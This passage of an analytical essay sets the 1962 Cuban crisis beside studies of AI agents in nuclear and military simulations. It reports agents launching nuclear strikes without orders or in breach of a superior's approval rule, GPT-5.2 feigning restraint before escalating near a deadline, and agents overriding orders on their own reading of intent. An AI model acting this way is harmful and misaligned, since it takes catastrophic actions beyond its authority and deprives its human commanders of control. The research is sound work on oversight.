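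For newer weapons, an error rate can't be calculated because there is no count of engagements. The known cases are also a biased sample, because inquiries are much more likely when the victims are allied airmen whose families and parliaments demand answers. If a munition destroys the wrong truck on an enemy road, nobody may know it was a mistake. Its successes may go unnoticed just as easily, including any occasions when it held fire and a frightened soldier would have fired.

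In the Tornado shootdown, a computer applied its criteria as written, a crew followed their rules, and together they killed two men on their own side. This one case proves that automated weapons can act against their operators' intent in this way, but the public record cannot show how often they do, or whether they do so more or less often than people.

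## Do language models follow an instruction or the intent behind it?

Patriot's computer could only apply its criteria as written. A language model processes its instructions as language, so it might detect that an order no longer serves its purpose, as a sensible officer would. Researchers can also run a model through the same simulated crisis a thousand times, which an army cannot do with real missile batteries. They have learned more about how readily models escalate than about how well they follow instructions. In one study that placed a model under a superior, the model rarely broke an explicit rule. We have much less reason to trust a model to identify what a leader wants when the wording of an order conflicts with it.

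### Agents with a superior

Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. These aims can conflict, for instance when an agent can complete its mission only by launching a nuclear strike. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such conflicts in 14,400 simulations across twelve models. When the agents had full authority to act, most of the models took the catastrophic step in between 13 and 99 per cent of runs, although nobody had told them to. Models with stronger reasoning were often more likely to take it.

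Those agents had permission, so they were not disobeying anyone. Only the runs in which a superior forbade the act or kept the authority to approve it bear on standing orders. Xu and colleagues tested the approval requirement only on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 1,000 runs of each scenario. Each set of results contained at most eight violations, and some contained none.

The rate was 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe the study as showing that models launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. That is accurate, but a reader could easily think it happened often.

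The rule's effect depends on how often GPT-4o would have launched without it. If it would have launched in 500 of the 1,000 runs, eight violations would mean that the rule prevented more than 98 per cent of the strikes. If it would have launched in only 20, the rule prevented 60 per cent.

Even a failure rate below one per cent matters if an agent makes many decisions. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred independent decisions is about 55 per cent. An agent that helps choose targets might have to observe a no-strike list a hundred times in a day, though no sensible government would give an agent that many opportunities to launch a nuclear weapon.

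The set-up was very different from a real command post, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge limits to its realism. They designed their scenarios to expose catastrophic behaviour, so the high rates under full authority don't estimate how often a model would behave this way in service. The test was probably too easy in one respect, because the agent knew what its superior had decided, whereas Pliyev's deputies could not find him and the ministry had not answered his requests. GPT-4o is also several generations behind the models that armed forces can now buy, and a newer model might obey either more or less reliably.

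### Models as national leaders

In the better-known experiments, the model plays a national leader. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders chose simultaneously, each announcing an intention and then taking an action that did not have to match it. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

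The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each percentage is apparently out of fourteen, counting both sides of the game that a model played against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
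| All-out strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These figures may overstate how often the models used tactical weapons. The threat of a strategic strike ranks above tactical use on Payne's ladder, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would count as having passed the tactical level too. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a leader's choice with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act by a subordinate. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

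No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the games may also have contributed, because every game had a winner, and a leader who expects to lose at the end has little to gain from conceding. GPT-5.2 went past the tactical level in about one in six of its appearances without a deadline, and in every game with a deadline.

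*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times by recommending one of a fixed set of options. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

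Payne's rates look far higher, partly because a model had many chances to cross a line in each game, which lasted about sixteen turns on average. A model with an 8 per cent chance of crossing a line on each turn would cross it in about three-quarters of sixteen-turn games, and one with a 1.9 per cent chance would cross it in about a quarter. The rest of the difference probably comes from playing against an opponent that was also escalating, and from trying to win.

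Neither experiment measures obedience, because the models had no orders to break. In Payne's experiment they played leaders, who had no superior to obey, and Jensen and colleagues asked them only for advice. A tendency to escalate is different from a tendency to disobey. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba but carried out Kennedy's blockade. Similarly, a model that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers might never make one without permission, while a model that always recommends restraint might still exceed its orders when a mission seemed to require it.

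A tendency to escalate does matter when a standing instruction doesn't cover a situation, because the agent then has something like field discretion and its own tendencies decide what it does. Armed forces can learn something from these results about how a model would use that discretion, but they should not take a low escalation rate as evidence that the model will obey a ban.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This inconsistency is a problem for obedience and discretion alike. Commanders issue standing orders largely so that they can predict what their forces will do, and a model whose answer changes when the question is repeated defeats that purpose. The researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs and used a setting that lets a model's answers vary, so a military could make an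 agent more consistent, but the agent might then give the same wrong answer every time.

### Earlier games

Researchers were studying machines with preset instructions before language models could play wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which human players set the autonomy of their forces in advance. The players used these settings partly to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. This was closer to the situation in October 1962 than most of the later experiments, because the players issued instructions and then had to deal with the consequences of what their forces did.

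A single game with human players can show how a failure might happen but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended more wargames, and evaluations of how much new weapons and ways of operating might encourage escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that strategists must now consider machines deterring people and each other. In such a crisis, software would also have to correctly interpret a threat like Kennedy's to Khrushchev.

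The first study of escalation by language models followed four years later. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented countries for up to fourteen turns. All five escalated, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. Some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

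Later studies have confirmed that models often escalate, but they also show that models differ widely and that the same model can behave very differently once it has a deadline. The country a model advises matters too. Seven of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be a reasonable view of a weak state with few other weapons, or a stereotype from the training data. The benchmark has no correct answers, so its results can't show which.

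Judging models by an outside standard can avoid that difficulty. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) assesses the legal and moral risk of the strikes that models choose in 90 simulations of 14 turns each. The laws of war are a kind of standing order, so this score comes closer to measuring compliance than a count of steps up an escalation ladder does.

### When the words and the purpose differ

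Suppose a commander orders an agent to jam every radio in a valley so that the enemy cannot call for artillery. An enemy unit then tries to surrender by radio. The order's wording requires the agent to keep jamming, but its purpose seems to allow an exception, unless the surrender is a trick. A direct test would run this situation many times, with real and false surrenders, and count how often the agent blocks a real one or lets a false one through. None of the experiments described here does that, though several are relevant to parts of the problem.

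A model that followed the purpose of an order should respond the same way to two orders with the same meaning, but models often don't. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Shrivastava and others, who found that rewording a prompt in a military crisis simulation changed the models' decisions. Running the same prompt again could also change them, so the wording explains only some of the variation. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Allies who gave the same model the same order in different languages could get different results.

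*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when someone states the purpose outright, using a wargame about a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players advised the president on rules of engagement, including the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalating the crisis. The researchers had 214 national security experts play the game in 48 teams, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate other teams.

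The researchers then compared simulations in which the models saw the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, with simulations in which they didn't. Knowing the priorities made each model less restrained. GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing at the Chinese vessels and letting the AI weapon fire automatically. GPT-4 became less likely to recommend "hold fire unless fired upon" or "hold fire without approval of the President", and GPT-4o became less likely to recommend the first of these.

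Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models did follow their instructions, each in its own way. This is a fair reading, because the president had put the crew's lives first and avoiding escalation last, and shooting early may protect a crew. But a president who mentions escalation at all presumably does not want his advisers to start a war over the other two priorities. The matter can't be settled, because the president is fictional and nobody can ask him what he meant. Even a statement of intent leaves things out, as economists would expect of any contract. This president ranked his aims but did not say how much risk to the ships he would accept to keep the peace.

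The human experts were also an imperfect standard. The accuracy of the AI weapon and the training of its crew varied between teams, but neither significantly affected the human teams' recommendations. The models matched the experts on about half of the possible actions and favoured "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. These results are more mixed than Payne's summary of the study, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

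The models were much worse at playing a character. When the researchers described all the players on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths", the models' choices did not change significantly. Telling one of these models to think like a cautious officer might not have made it cautious.

An agent may also stop following a standing instruction during a long task. Lamparth and colleagues had the models write out a discussion among the players before choosing, and varied its length. The longer the discussion, the less often the models chose passive options, such as holding fire unless the president approved. The discussions in the main experiment were only about a thousand words long, and the models were recommending a rule rather than following one. Still, the result is a reason to test an agent after it has worked for some time as well as at the start.

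Payne's games offer similar evidence. In one of them, GPT-5.2 spent eighteen turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, one turn before the deadline. Nobody had given it a rule against this. A tester who stopped after ten turns would have recorded the model as cautious. An agent can behave differently when it is close to failing at its task, and a short test may never reach that point.

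### Training for intent

Developers want models to understand what people mean, partly because a model that follows instructions literally makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". The other values are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

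According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions have to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This reasoning resembles the argument about incomplete contracts. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits that OpenAI and the developers have set.

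Under the updated Model Spec, as described in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider other evidence of what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the likely meanings. If it suspects that the person would regret the request on reflection, it should check. It must not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. It also has to accept correction and shutdown, and to report any disagreement openly instead of acting on it.

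OpenAI recognises that a model that takes every instruction literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, where judgment is most useful. It also recognises that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model may point out what a user has overlooked, but may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

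General Grechko acted on a guess about what Pliyev would approve, which is roughly what this passage warns against. An agent that followed the Spec would have told its superiors that the aircraft was about to escape with its photographs and waited for their answer.

A model has to be trained to follow a written principle. In outline, developers produce examples of good and bad behaviour, score the model's answers against the written guidance, and adjust the model so that better answers become more likely. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this kind of training shifts probabilities but doesn't guarantee any behaviour. They also note that developers find it hard to turn an abstract aim, such as ethical rules of engagement, into something they can train a model on.

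The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal, and Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new ones are too easy. In these, several considerations favour the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when considerations conflict. One of the Spec's examples is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Most people would agree on how to handle that, but they might disagree about whether to keep jamming a radio that could be carrying a surrender.

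OpenAI has admitted that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring other training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which cites Reuters. Earlier, in March, Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which covers conflicting instructions among much else (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). Such tests help, but a good score only shows how a model behaved in the situations the testers thought to include.

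Fujimoto and Benz compare this with arms control. Inspectors once had to distinguish a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, and they did it by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for a language model. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think the methods for doing so yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

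A military also could not rely on the Spec alone to establish whose intent a model should serve. If a defence office built an application on an OpenAI model, the office would be the developer and its officers the users. The president would have no place in that ranking unless someone included him in the instructions. A model could then faithfully serve an officer's intent even if it departed from the president's, much as a loyal crew at Banes fired the missiles that Grechko wanted fired.

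### What a wrong guess costs

A system that is free to infer intent will sometimes infer it wrongly, and this can happen even when the order was good. Most orders, most of the time, still match what the leader wants, but the risk is easy to underestimate because discussions of literal obedience tend to focus on bad orders.

If 10 of 1,000 orders have gone out of date, an agent that carries out every order literally gets 10 wrong. A second agent departs from an order whenever it concludes that the leader's aims have changed. If it spots 9 of the 10 outdated orders but misjudges 2 per cent of the 990 good ones, or about 20, it gets about 21 wrong, roughly twice as many as the literal agent. It would have to misjudge fewer than 1 per cent of the good orders to do better than the literal agent.

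The numbers are invented, and the answer changes if orders go out of date quickly. If 100 of the 1,000 orders no longer match the leader's wishes, the literal agent gets 100 wrong. The second agent, with its skill unchanged, follows 10 outdated orders and departs from 18 good ones, so it gets 28 wrong. Freedom to infer intent is therefore most valuable in a fast-moving crisis. But that is also when an agent is least likely to know what its leader has just decided, so it would probably infer intent less accurately.

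Counting errors also gives them equal weight, though they are seldom equally serious. An agent that wrongly departs from an order to attack may lose an opportunity or a ship, while one that wrongly departs from an order to hold fire may start a war. An adversary can also exploit an agent's freedom to depart from orders, for example by faking a surrender if he knows the agent will stop jamming for one.

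Inferring intent also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. If an agent that follows orders literally does something terrible, investigators can read the order and see whether it called for the act, as the British inquiry did with Patriot's classification criteria. If the agent acted on its own idea of what the commander wanted, investigators have to reconstruct that idea, but a model's explanation of its reasons may be unreliable, and the commander can claim to have meant something else.

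OpenAI's remedy for most of this is to have the model ask for clarification. That is easy when the user is at a keyboard. On a battlefield, the answer may come too late, and an agent that has lost its communications link can't ask anyone. It must then either follow the order as written or act on its best guess at the intent, and its developers and commanders must decide before deployment which of these two flawed options it will take.

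## Would a machine in the same posts have done better in 1962?

Several officers in October 1962 faced much the same choice as an AI agent that has lost contact. A machine that strictly obeyed orders in their posts would probably have saved Major Anderson over Cuba and changed nothing over Alaska. On the submarine B-59, the outcome would have depended on orders that historians still cannot read.

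The replays assume that the machine gets the officer's orders, sees and hears at least as much as he did, and controls the weapon directly. It can reach superiors only when he could, and everyone else behaves as they did in 1962. A *literal machine* applies the issued rule exactly and holds fire unless the rule permits a shot. An *inferring machine* acts on its best estimate of what the political leader wants.

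### The air-defence headquarters in Cuba

A literal machine in General Grechko's place would have let Anderson's U-2 fly home, because Anderson was not attacking anyone and because General Pliyev had not confirmed the shot. Grechko feared that Anderson's film would reveal the cruise missiles near Guantánamo, but no rule allowed him to shoot for that reason.

This result depends on how the programmers defined an attack. If they had programmed in the crews' expectation that bombers follow reconnaissance aircraft, the machine might have fired on Anderson as soon as he came within range. Obedience could also have done harm. If American bombers had arrived while Pliyev was ill, a machine that needed his confirmation would have tracked them without firing.

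A machine that inferred what Moscow wanted is harder to predict. Moscow began broadcasting Khrushchev's new proposal as Anderson entered Cuban airspace, so a machine that monitored the radio would have had more than an hour to conclude that Moscow wanted no incident. But the proposal included a new demand about Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers took it as a hardening of the Soviet position. Without the broadcast, the machine would have relied mainly on Moscow's instructions to prepare for a landing and keep the missile sites hidden, and it might have decided to fire, as Grechko did.

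### The conning tower of B-59

Whether a machine would have done better on B-59 depends on which version of the torpedo orders is true. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compares two books about the submarines. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi says that a captain could use the torpedo only on a special order from the defence minister. In the book by Peter Huchthausen, an American naval veteran, an admiral permits its use if the Americans attack, whether the boat is submerged or has been forced to surface. Drent finds this version less credible because it comes from imagined dialogue and because a captain later in the same book opens sealed instructions that agree with Mozgovoi's version.

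The spoken exception for a hole in the hull falls in between. In The Maritime Executive's *Cuban missile crisis when Soviet subs nearly used nuclear arms*, Captain Ketov recalls that Vice-Admiral Rassokha dictated the exception to the captains, then advised them to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards.

| Version of the orders | When the captain may fire | What a literal machine would have done |
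|---|---|---|
| Mozgovoi | On the defence minister's special order | Held fire |
| Ketov | If the hull has a hole, or Moscow orders it | Held fire, unless it mistook other damage for a hole |
| Huchthausen | If the Americans attack | Quite possibly fired |

Under Mozgovoi's version of the orders, a machine that followed them literally would have been safer than Captain Savitsky. Under Ketov's version, much would have depended on how the machine detected a hole in the hull. Drent reports that B-59's packing glands leaked and that salt water had contaminated the diesel cooling system, so software that inferred a hole from rising water might have mistaken a leak for one. Huchthausen's version could have been fatal, because after hours of explosions around the boat a machine could easily have concluded that the Americans were attacking.

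The American notice about signalling charges might have prevented that mistake. Drent says Savitsky had received it through Moscow's submarine broadcast, but the National Security Archive reports that the captains denied this. If Drent is right, Savitsky called for the torpedo in a rage even though he had been told what the charges meant, and a machine would not have forgotten. But the notice described four or five explosions, while aircraft, helicopters and three destroyers all dropped charges on B-59. A machine listening for a single group of five might not have recognised the signal.

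A machine that followed its orders literally would also have obeyed the one never to be forced to the surface. It would have kept the submarine down as the carbon dioxide rose, until the crew died or somebody overrode it. Savitsky surfaced, which was probably the best decision anyone made aboard B-59 that day.

A machine that correctly inferred Khrushchev's intent would have held fire, since he regarded nuclear war as suicidal. But Rassokha was among the last superiors to speak to the captains, and a machine that inferred Khrushchev's intent from Rassokha's words would have concluded almost the opposite.

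There may have been a second crisis after the submarine surfaced. Unlike the three main witnesses, the torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, describes two crises, according to Peace News's summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. In Leonenko's account, Savitsky called for the torpedo under water and again on the surface, after an American Neptune patrol aircraft fired tracer near the boat. The aircraft also dropped incendiary devices to trigger its cameras, and the flashes were blinding.

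This time the target was the destroyer *Cony*, whose captain had ordered a signalman to flash an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov saw the message and shouted to Savitsky to stop. A machine with a camera might have read the Morse code as quickly as the signalman sent it. An inferring machine could then have treated the apology as good evidence that no war had begun. A literal machine under Huchthausen's version of the rule might have fired anyway, because the rule made no exception for an attacker who apologised.

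### The fighters over Alaska

A machine that followed its orders literally would have held fire over Alaska, as the F-102 pilots did. The president had not authorized the pilots to use their nuclear missiles, and Eisenhower's advance authority was for use against bombers, not a few MiGs chasing Captain Maultsby's U-2. According to the National Security Archive, a panel advising Washington in 1955 had urged "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" against approaching bombers still far from their targets.

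Holding fire might even have been easier for a machine. Dobbs (2008) describes the dilemma of Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, a 26-year-old not long out of flight school, who wondered what he would do if he met the MiGs. His only defence was a nuclear warhead. Using it was almost unthinkable, but letting a Soviet fighter attack him went against a pilot's instincts. The air force could have accepted the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, because no pilot's life would have been at risk.

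A machine that inferred the aims behind its orders would have had to choose between two, because the Strategic Air Command wanted the U-2 protected and Kennedy wanted no nuclear explosion. Without instructions on how to rank them, it would have had no basis for putting Kennedy's aim first.

By then, technicians on the ground at Galena had already taken the most dangerous step. They had loaded the nuclear missiles because the alert procedure required it, as a literal machine would have. An inferring machine could have helped most before take-off, by asking whether anyone wanted nuclear missiles on an escort mission, though any officer at the base could have asked the same question.

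### A machine trained on the doctrine of the time

In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Michael O'Hanlon argues that an AI system given a much bigger decision, and trained on the ideas, doctrines and procedures of 1962, might have started a nuclear war. Washington regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions. No sensor could show that the warheads were absent. A "cautious" machine would therefore have destroyed the missiles before they became operational, and Soviet submarine captains or troops near Guantánamo might have answered with nuclear weapons.

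Kennedy decided otherwise. O'Hanlon attributes this partly to the president's combat experience in the Second World War and to his having seen the government bungle the Bay of Pigs landing. O'Hanlon also concludes that any ban on AI starting a nuclear war should cover conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons. That seems right, because a machine could obey a narrower ban and still provoke a nuclear reply.

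The argument is convincing for a system that learns to imitate what officials recommend, since most of Kennedy's officials recommended bombing at first. It is less convincing for one that can compare the likely consequences of bombing and waiting. It also applies more to the inferring machine than to the literal one. Moscow's rule for its anti-aircraft batteries was more cautious than the generals in Cuba, so a machine that obeyed the rule would not have acted on their doctrine. An inferring machine would have had to fill the gaps in its orders, and the prevailing doctrine was the obvious source.

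O'Hanlon adds two cases from 1983. In September, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. That autumn, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Soviet forces saw what looked like nuclear warheads on Western aircraft and readied real ones of their own. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, advised his superiors not to respond in kind.

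Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, so he judged the alarm false. That rule would be fairly easy to program, but someone would have to think of it before the alarm sounded. A machine without it could plausibly have got his case wrong.

In all three of O'Hanlon's cases, a person held back. But people also created the danger in 1962. Grechko and Garbuz broke a clear order, Savitsky probably called for a nuclear torpedo because of a misunderstanding, and some advisers wanted to bomb Cuba.

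In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former American Ranger officer Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, snipers' reports and confirmation from his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. The fire went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he would still leave the decision to a person.

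O'Hanlon warns against assuming that humans will always show restraint, and accepts that very good AI might have advised restraint in these cases, perhaps better than some people would have. He still thinks the decision is too momentous to entrust to a machine. If a single mistake could start a nuclear war, a good average record is not much comfort, whether it belongs to a machine or an officer.

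### Where officers and machines differ

A machine's clearest advantage is that it does not tire or panic. Johnson (2023) writes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that long hours, too little rest and the strain of momentous decisions all impair judgment in a crisis. B-59's officers suffered from all three in stifling heat. A computer aboard would have avoided these effects, but it would have depended on the same nearly exhausted batteries.

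A machine's clearest disadvantage is that its errors can repeat across copies. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) wants investigators to be able to find a fault in a military AI system before it "repeats at scale". The four submarines sent to Cuba had captains with different temperaments, whereas four copies of one program, given the same orders and signals, would probably have made the same choice.

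Four identical machines could be safer than four captains, even though they would all make the same mistake. Suppose each captain had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly firing his nuclear torpedo. The chance that at least one would fire is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If the machines had the same 5 per cent chance and faced identical situations, either all four would fire or none would, so the chance of any shot would stay at 5 per cent. The machines are therefore safer if a single nuclear explosion would start the war anyway, while the captains are safer if a government could survive one mistake but not four.

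A second copy of the same program would also have been a poor check on the first, because with the same sensor data it would usually have produced the same answer. Arkhipov could correct Savitsky because he saw something the captain had missed.

Speed is an advantage only when the decision is right. Johnson argues that crisis management at machine speed would displace careful diplomacy and subtle signals, such as one side showing that it will hold fire for now. Delay helped several times in 1962. In Ketov's account, the blocked ladder gave Arkhipov time to call Savitsky back. An electronic order would have reached the torpedo immediately. Engineers can build a pause into these machines, but militaries often buy them because they have no time to wait.

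Both people and machines can be fooled. While Maultsby was lost over Siberia, American navigators told him to turn left, and then an unfamiliar voice over the radio used his call sign and told him to turn thirty degrees right. When the voice later gave another false heading, Maultsby challenged it with a code that only a genuine operator would know, and got no answer. Dobbs presumes that the Soviets were trying to lure him in. A machine could have made the same check every time without needing to be suspicious.

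According to Huchthausen, who served on the destroyer *Blandy*, the ship's sonar operators first mistook decoys from B-130, another of the four submarines, for torpedoes, and the captain prepared to fire. Software might have made the same mistake. Johnson also worries about data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data that a system depends on. If the enemy does this during training, the machine may still have the error when a crisis comes, and a password will not reveal it.

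An officer may also know things that his orders leave out. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers try to work out which it is from behaviour and context, and he thinks machines cannot really do this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as high altitude and the open ocean.

Soviet radar followed Anderson easily in 1962. The problem for the officers in the three posts was that they did not know what their governments were doing, and being human did not help them find out. Getto recalls the charge of the Light Brigade in 1854. Lord Raglan, watching from a ridge, ordered his cavalry to stop the enemy removing some guns. The officers in the valley could see only a different, heavily defended Russian battery. They charged it, and within twenty minutes 278 of the 670 men were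 dead or wounded. Getto tells the story as a warning about AI, but humans gave the vague order and humans obeyed it.

Johnson admits that his case is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation to test it against. The replays are mostly deductive too, so they can show what a machine's behaviour would have depended on, but not how often it would have done better than an officer.

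### How far to trust the comparison

Glaeser discusses how historical analogies mislead. American politicians of the Cold War constantly cited Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, as proof that one must never negotiate with an aggressor. Glaeser accepts that a careful analogy can suggest useful questions, but thinks rules of thumb cannot identify the good analogies. That requires finding out which institutional arrangements produced the old result and whether they still exist. Because institutions change, he thinks the best time to learn from a crisis is right after it.

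By that standard, some lessons from 1962 still apply. Commanders still have to give people or machines the ability to fire before knowing whether they will want it used, and communications still fail. As Johnson notes, leaders also tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made that mistake.

Other parts are less relevant today. The historian Sergey Radchenko points out in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) that Washington and Moscow now have secure direct communications, better warning systems and much tighter control of their nuclear weapons. He considers unauthorised launches practically unthinkable today. B-59 is therefore a better precedent for a jammed drone than for the big nuclear arsenals, because the drone's operators may be as unable to reach it as Moscow was to reach the submarine.

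The replays are also artificial because they replace one officer and leave everything else the same. An army that used machines would write different orders for them, and its enemy would behave differently too. Glaeser doubts that automation would bring perfect control, which would require continuous communication that nobody could manipulate, perfect information from the field and people who behaved like automatons. He argues that AI could replace the people but would leave the system "at the mercy of algorithms" built from past experience, which may or may not suit the next crisis.

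Selection distorts the evidence further. Every famous nuclear near miss ended without a nuclear war, since a war would have left a very different historical record, if any. The public also remembers dramatic cases, and Radchenko says historians have incentives to supply them. He cites another historian's view that the chance of Savitsky's actions causing a nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that procedures stop ninety of a hundred dangerous errors, and that officers who depart from procedure stop nine of the other ten. The nine officers become famous, but hardly anyone hears about the ninety errors that procedures stopped. A reader who knows only the nine stories will think that procedures always fail and officers always succeed, although each succeeded nine times out of ten.

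## How can standing instructions be kept in line with current intent?

Around the time of the Cuban crisis and in the decade after it, the United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct line and later agreed on how their warships should behave near each other. Each measure addressed a failure that was visible in 1962, but none provided a way to detect an authorised order that had gone out of date, which is a harder problem for a machine out of contact than the ones these measures addressed.

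### Locks, a hotline and rules for warships

A *permissive action link* is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the crisis, largely because allied forces had warheads close at hand with few Americans guarding them. The lock helps prevent unauthorised use because someone who has the weapon still needs the code to use it. The Soviet torpedo on B-59 and the Soviet tactical warheads in Cuba seem to have had no comparable lock.

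The public record shows no unauthorized firing of a nuclear weapon before or since then, so it is hard to say how much the locks have contributed. The American navy left them off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War, because a crew that needed a code from Washington could not retaliate if Washington had been destroyed. A lock also does not prevent an officer from acting on an obsolete order, because an officer with the authority to fire will also have the code.

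The Moscow–Washington hotline, a teleprinter link opened in August 1963, let leaders exchange messages faster. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet officers would not mistake them for an attack. But leaders can only explain what they know about, and during the missile crisis Kennedy did not hear of Captain Maultsby's flight until it was nearly over.

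The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea was meant to stop American and Soviet captains from provoking each other. In the 1960s, their crews had blocked each other's ships, flown low over decks and aimed guns. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other, stop simulating attacks and use agreed signals, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. By most accounts dangerous encounters became much rarer, though better relations between the governments may explain part of the improvement. The agreement did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreed signals improved on the arrangement in 1962, when Washington sent Moscow a surfacing procedure and assumed that Soviet captains would follow it. But the agreement does little to help a submerged crew that cannot receive messages from its own headquarters.

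### Limits that a machine takes with it

A machine that has lost contact is bound only by the limits people set before it left. The simplest limit is an end time. If permission to fire lapses after an hour unless somebody renews it, a forgotten order expires by itself. Standing orders normally have no end date and can last for decades. According to Feaver and Geers, several American commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons from Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's, and the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of it only in 1976. The public still does not know whether any remains.

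Permission that expires may run out in the middle of a fight, and somebody has to keep renewing it. Renewal also helps only if the person doing it reconsiders the instructions. When Johnson approved Eisenhower's instructions again in 1964, he left them basically unchanged. An officer who has to renew fifty permissions in one morning is unlikely to reconsider each one.

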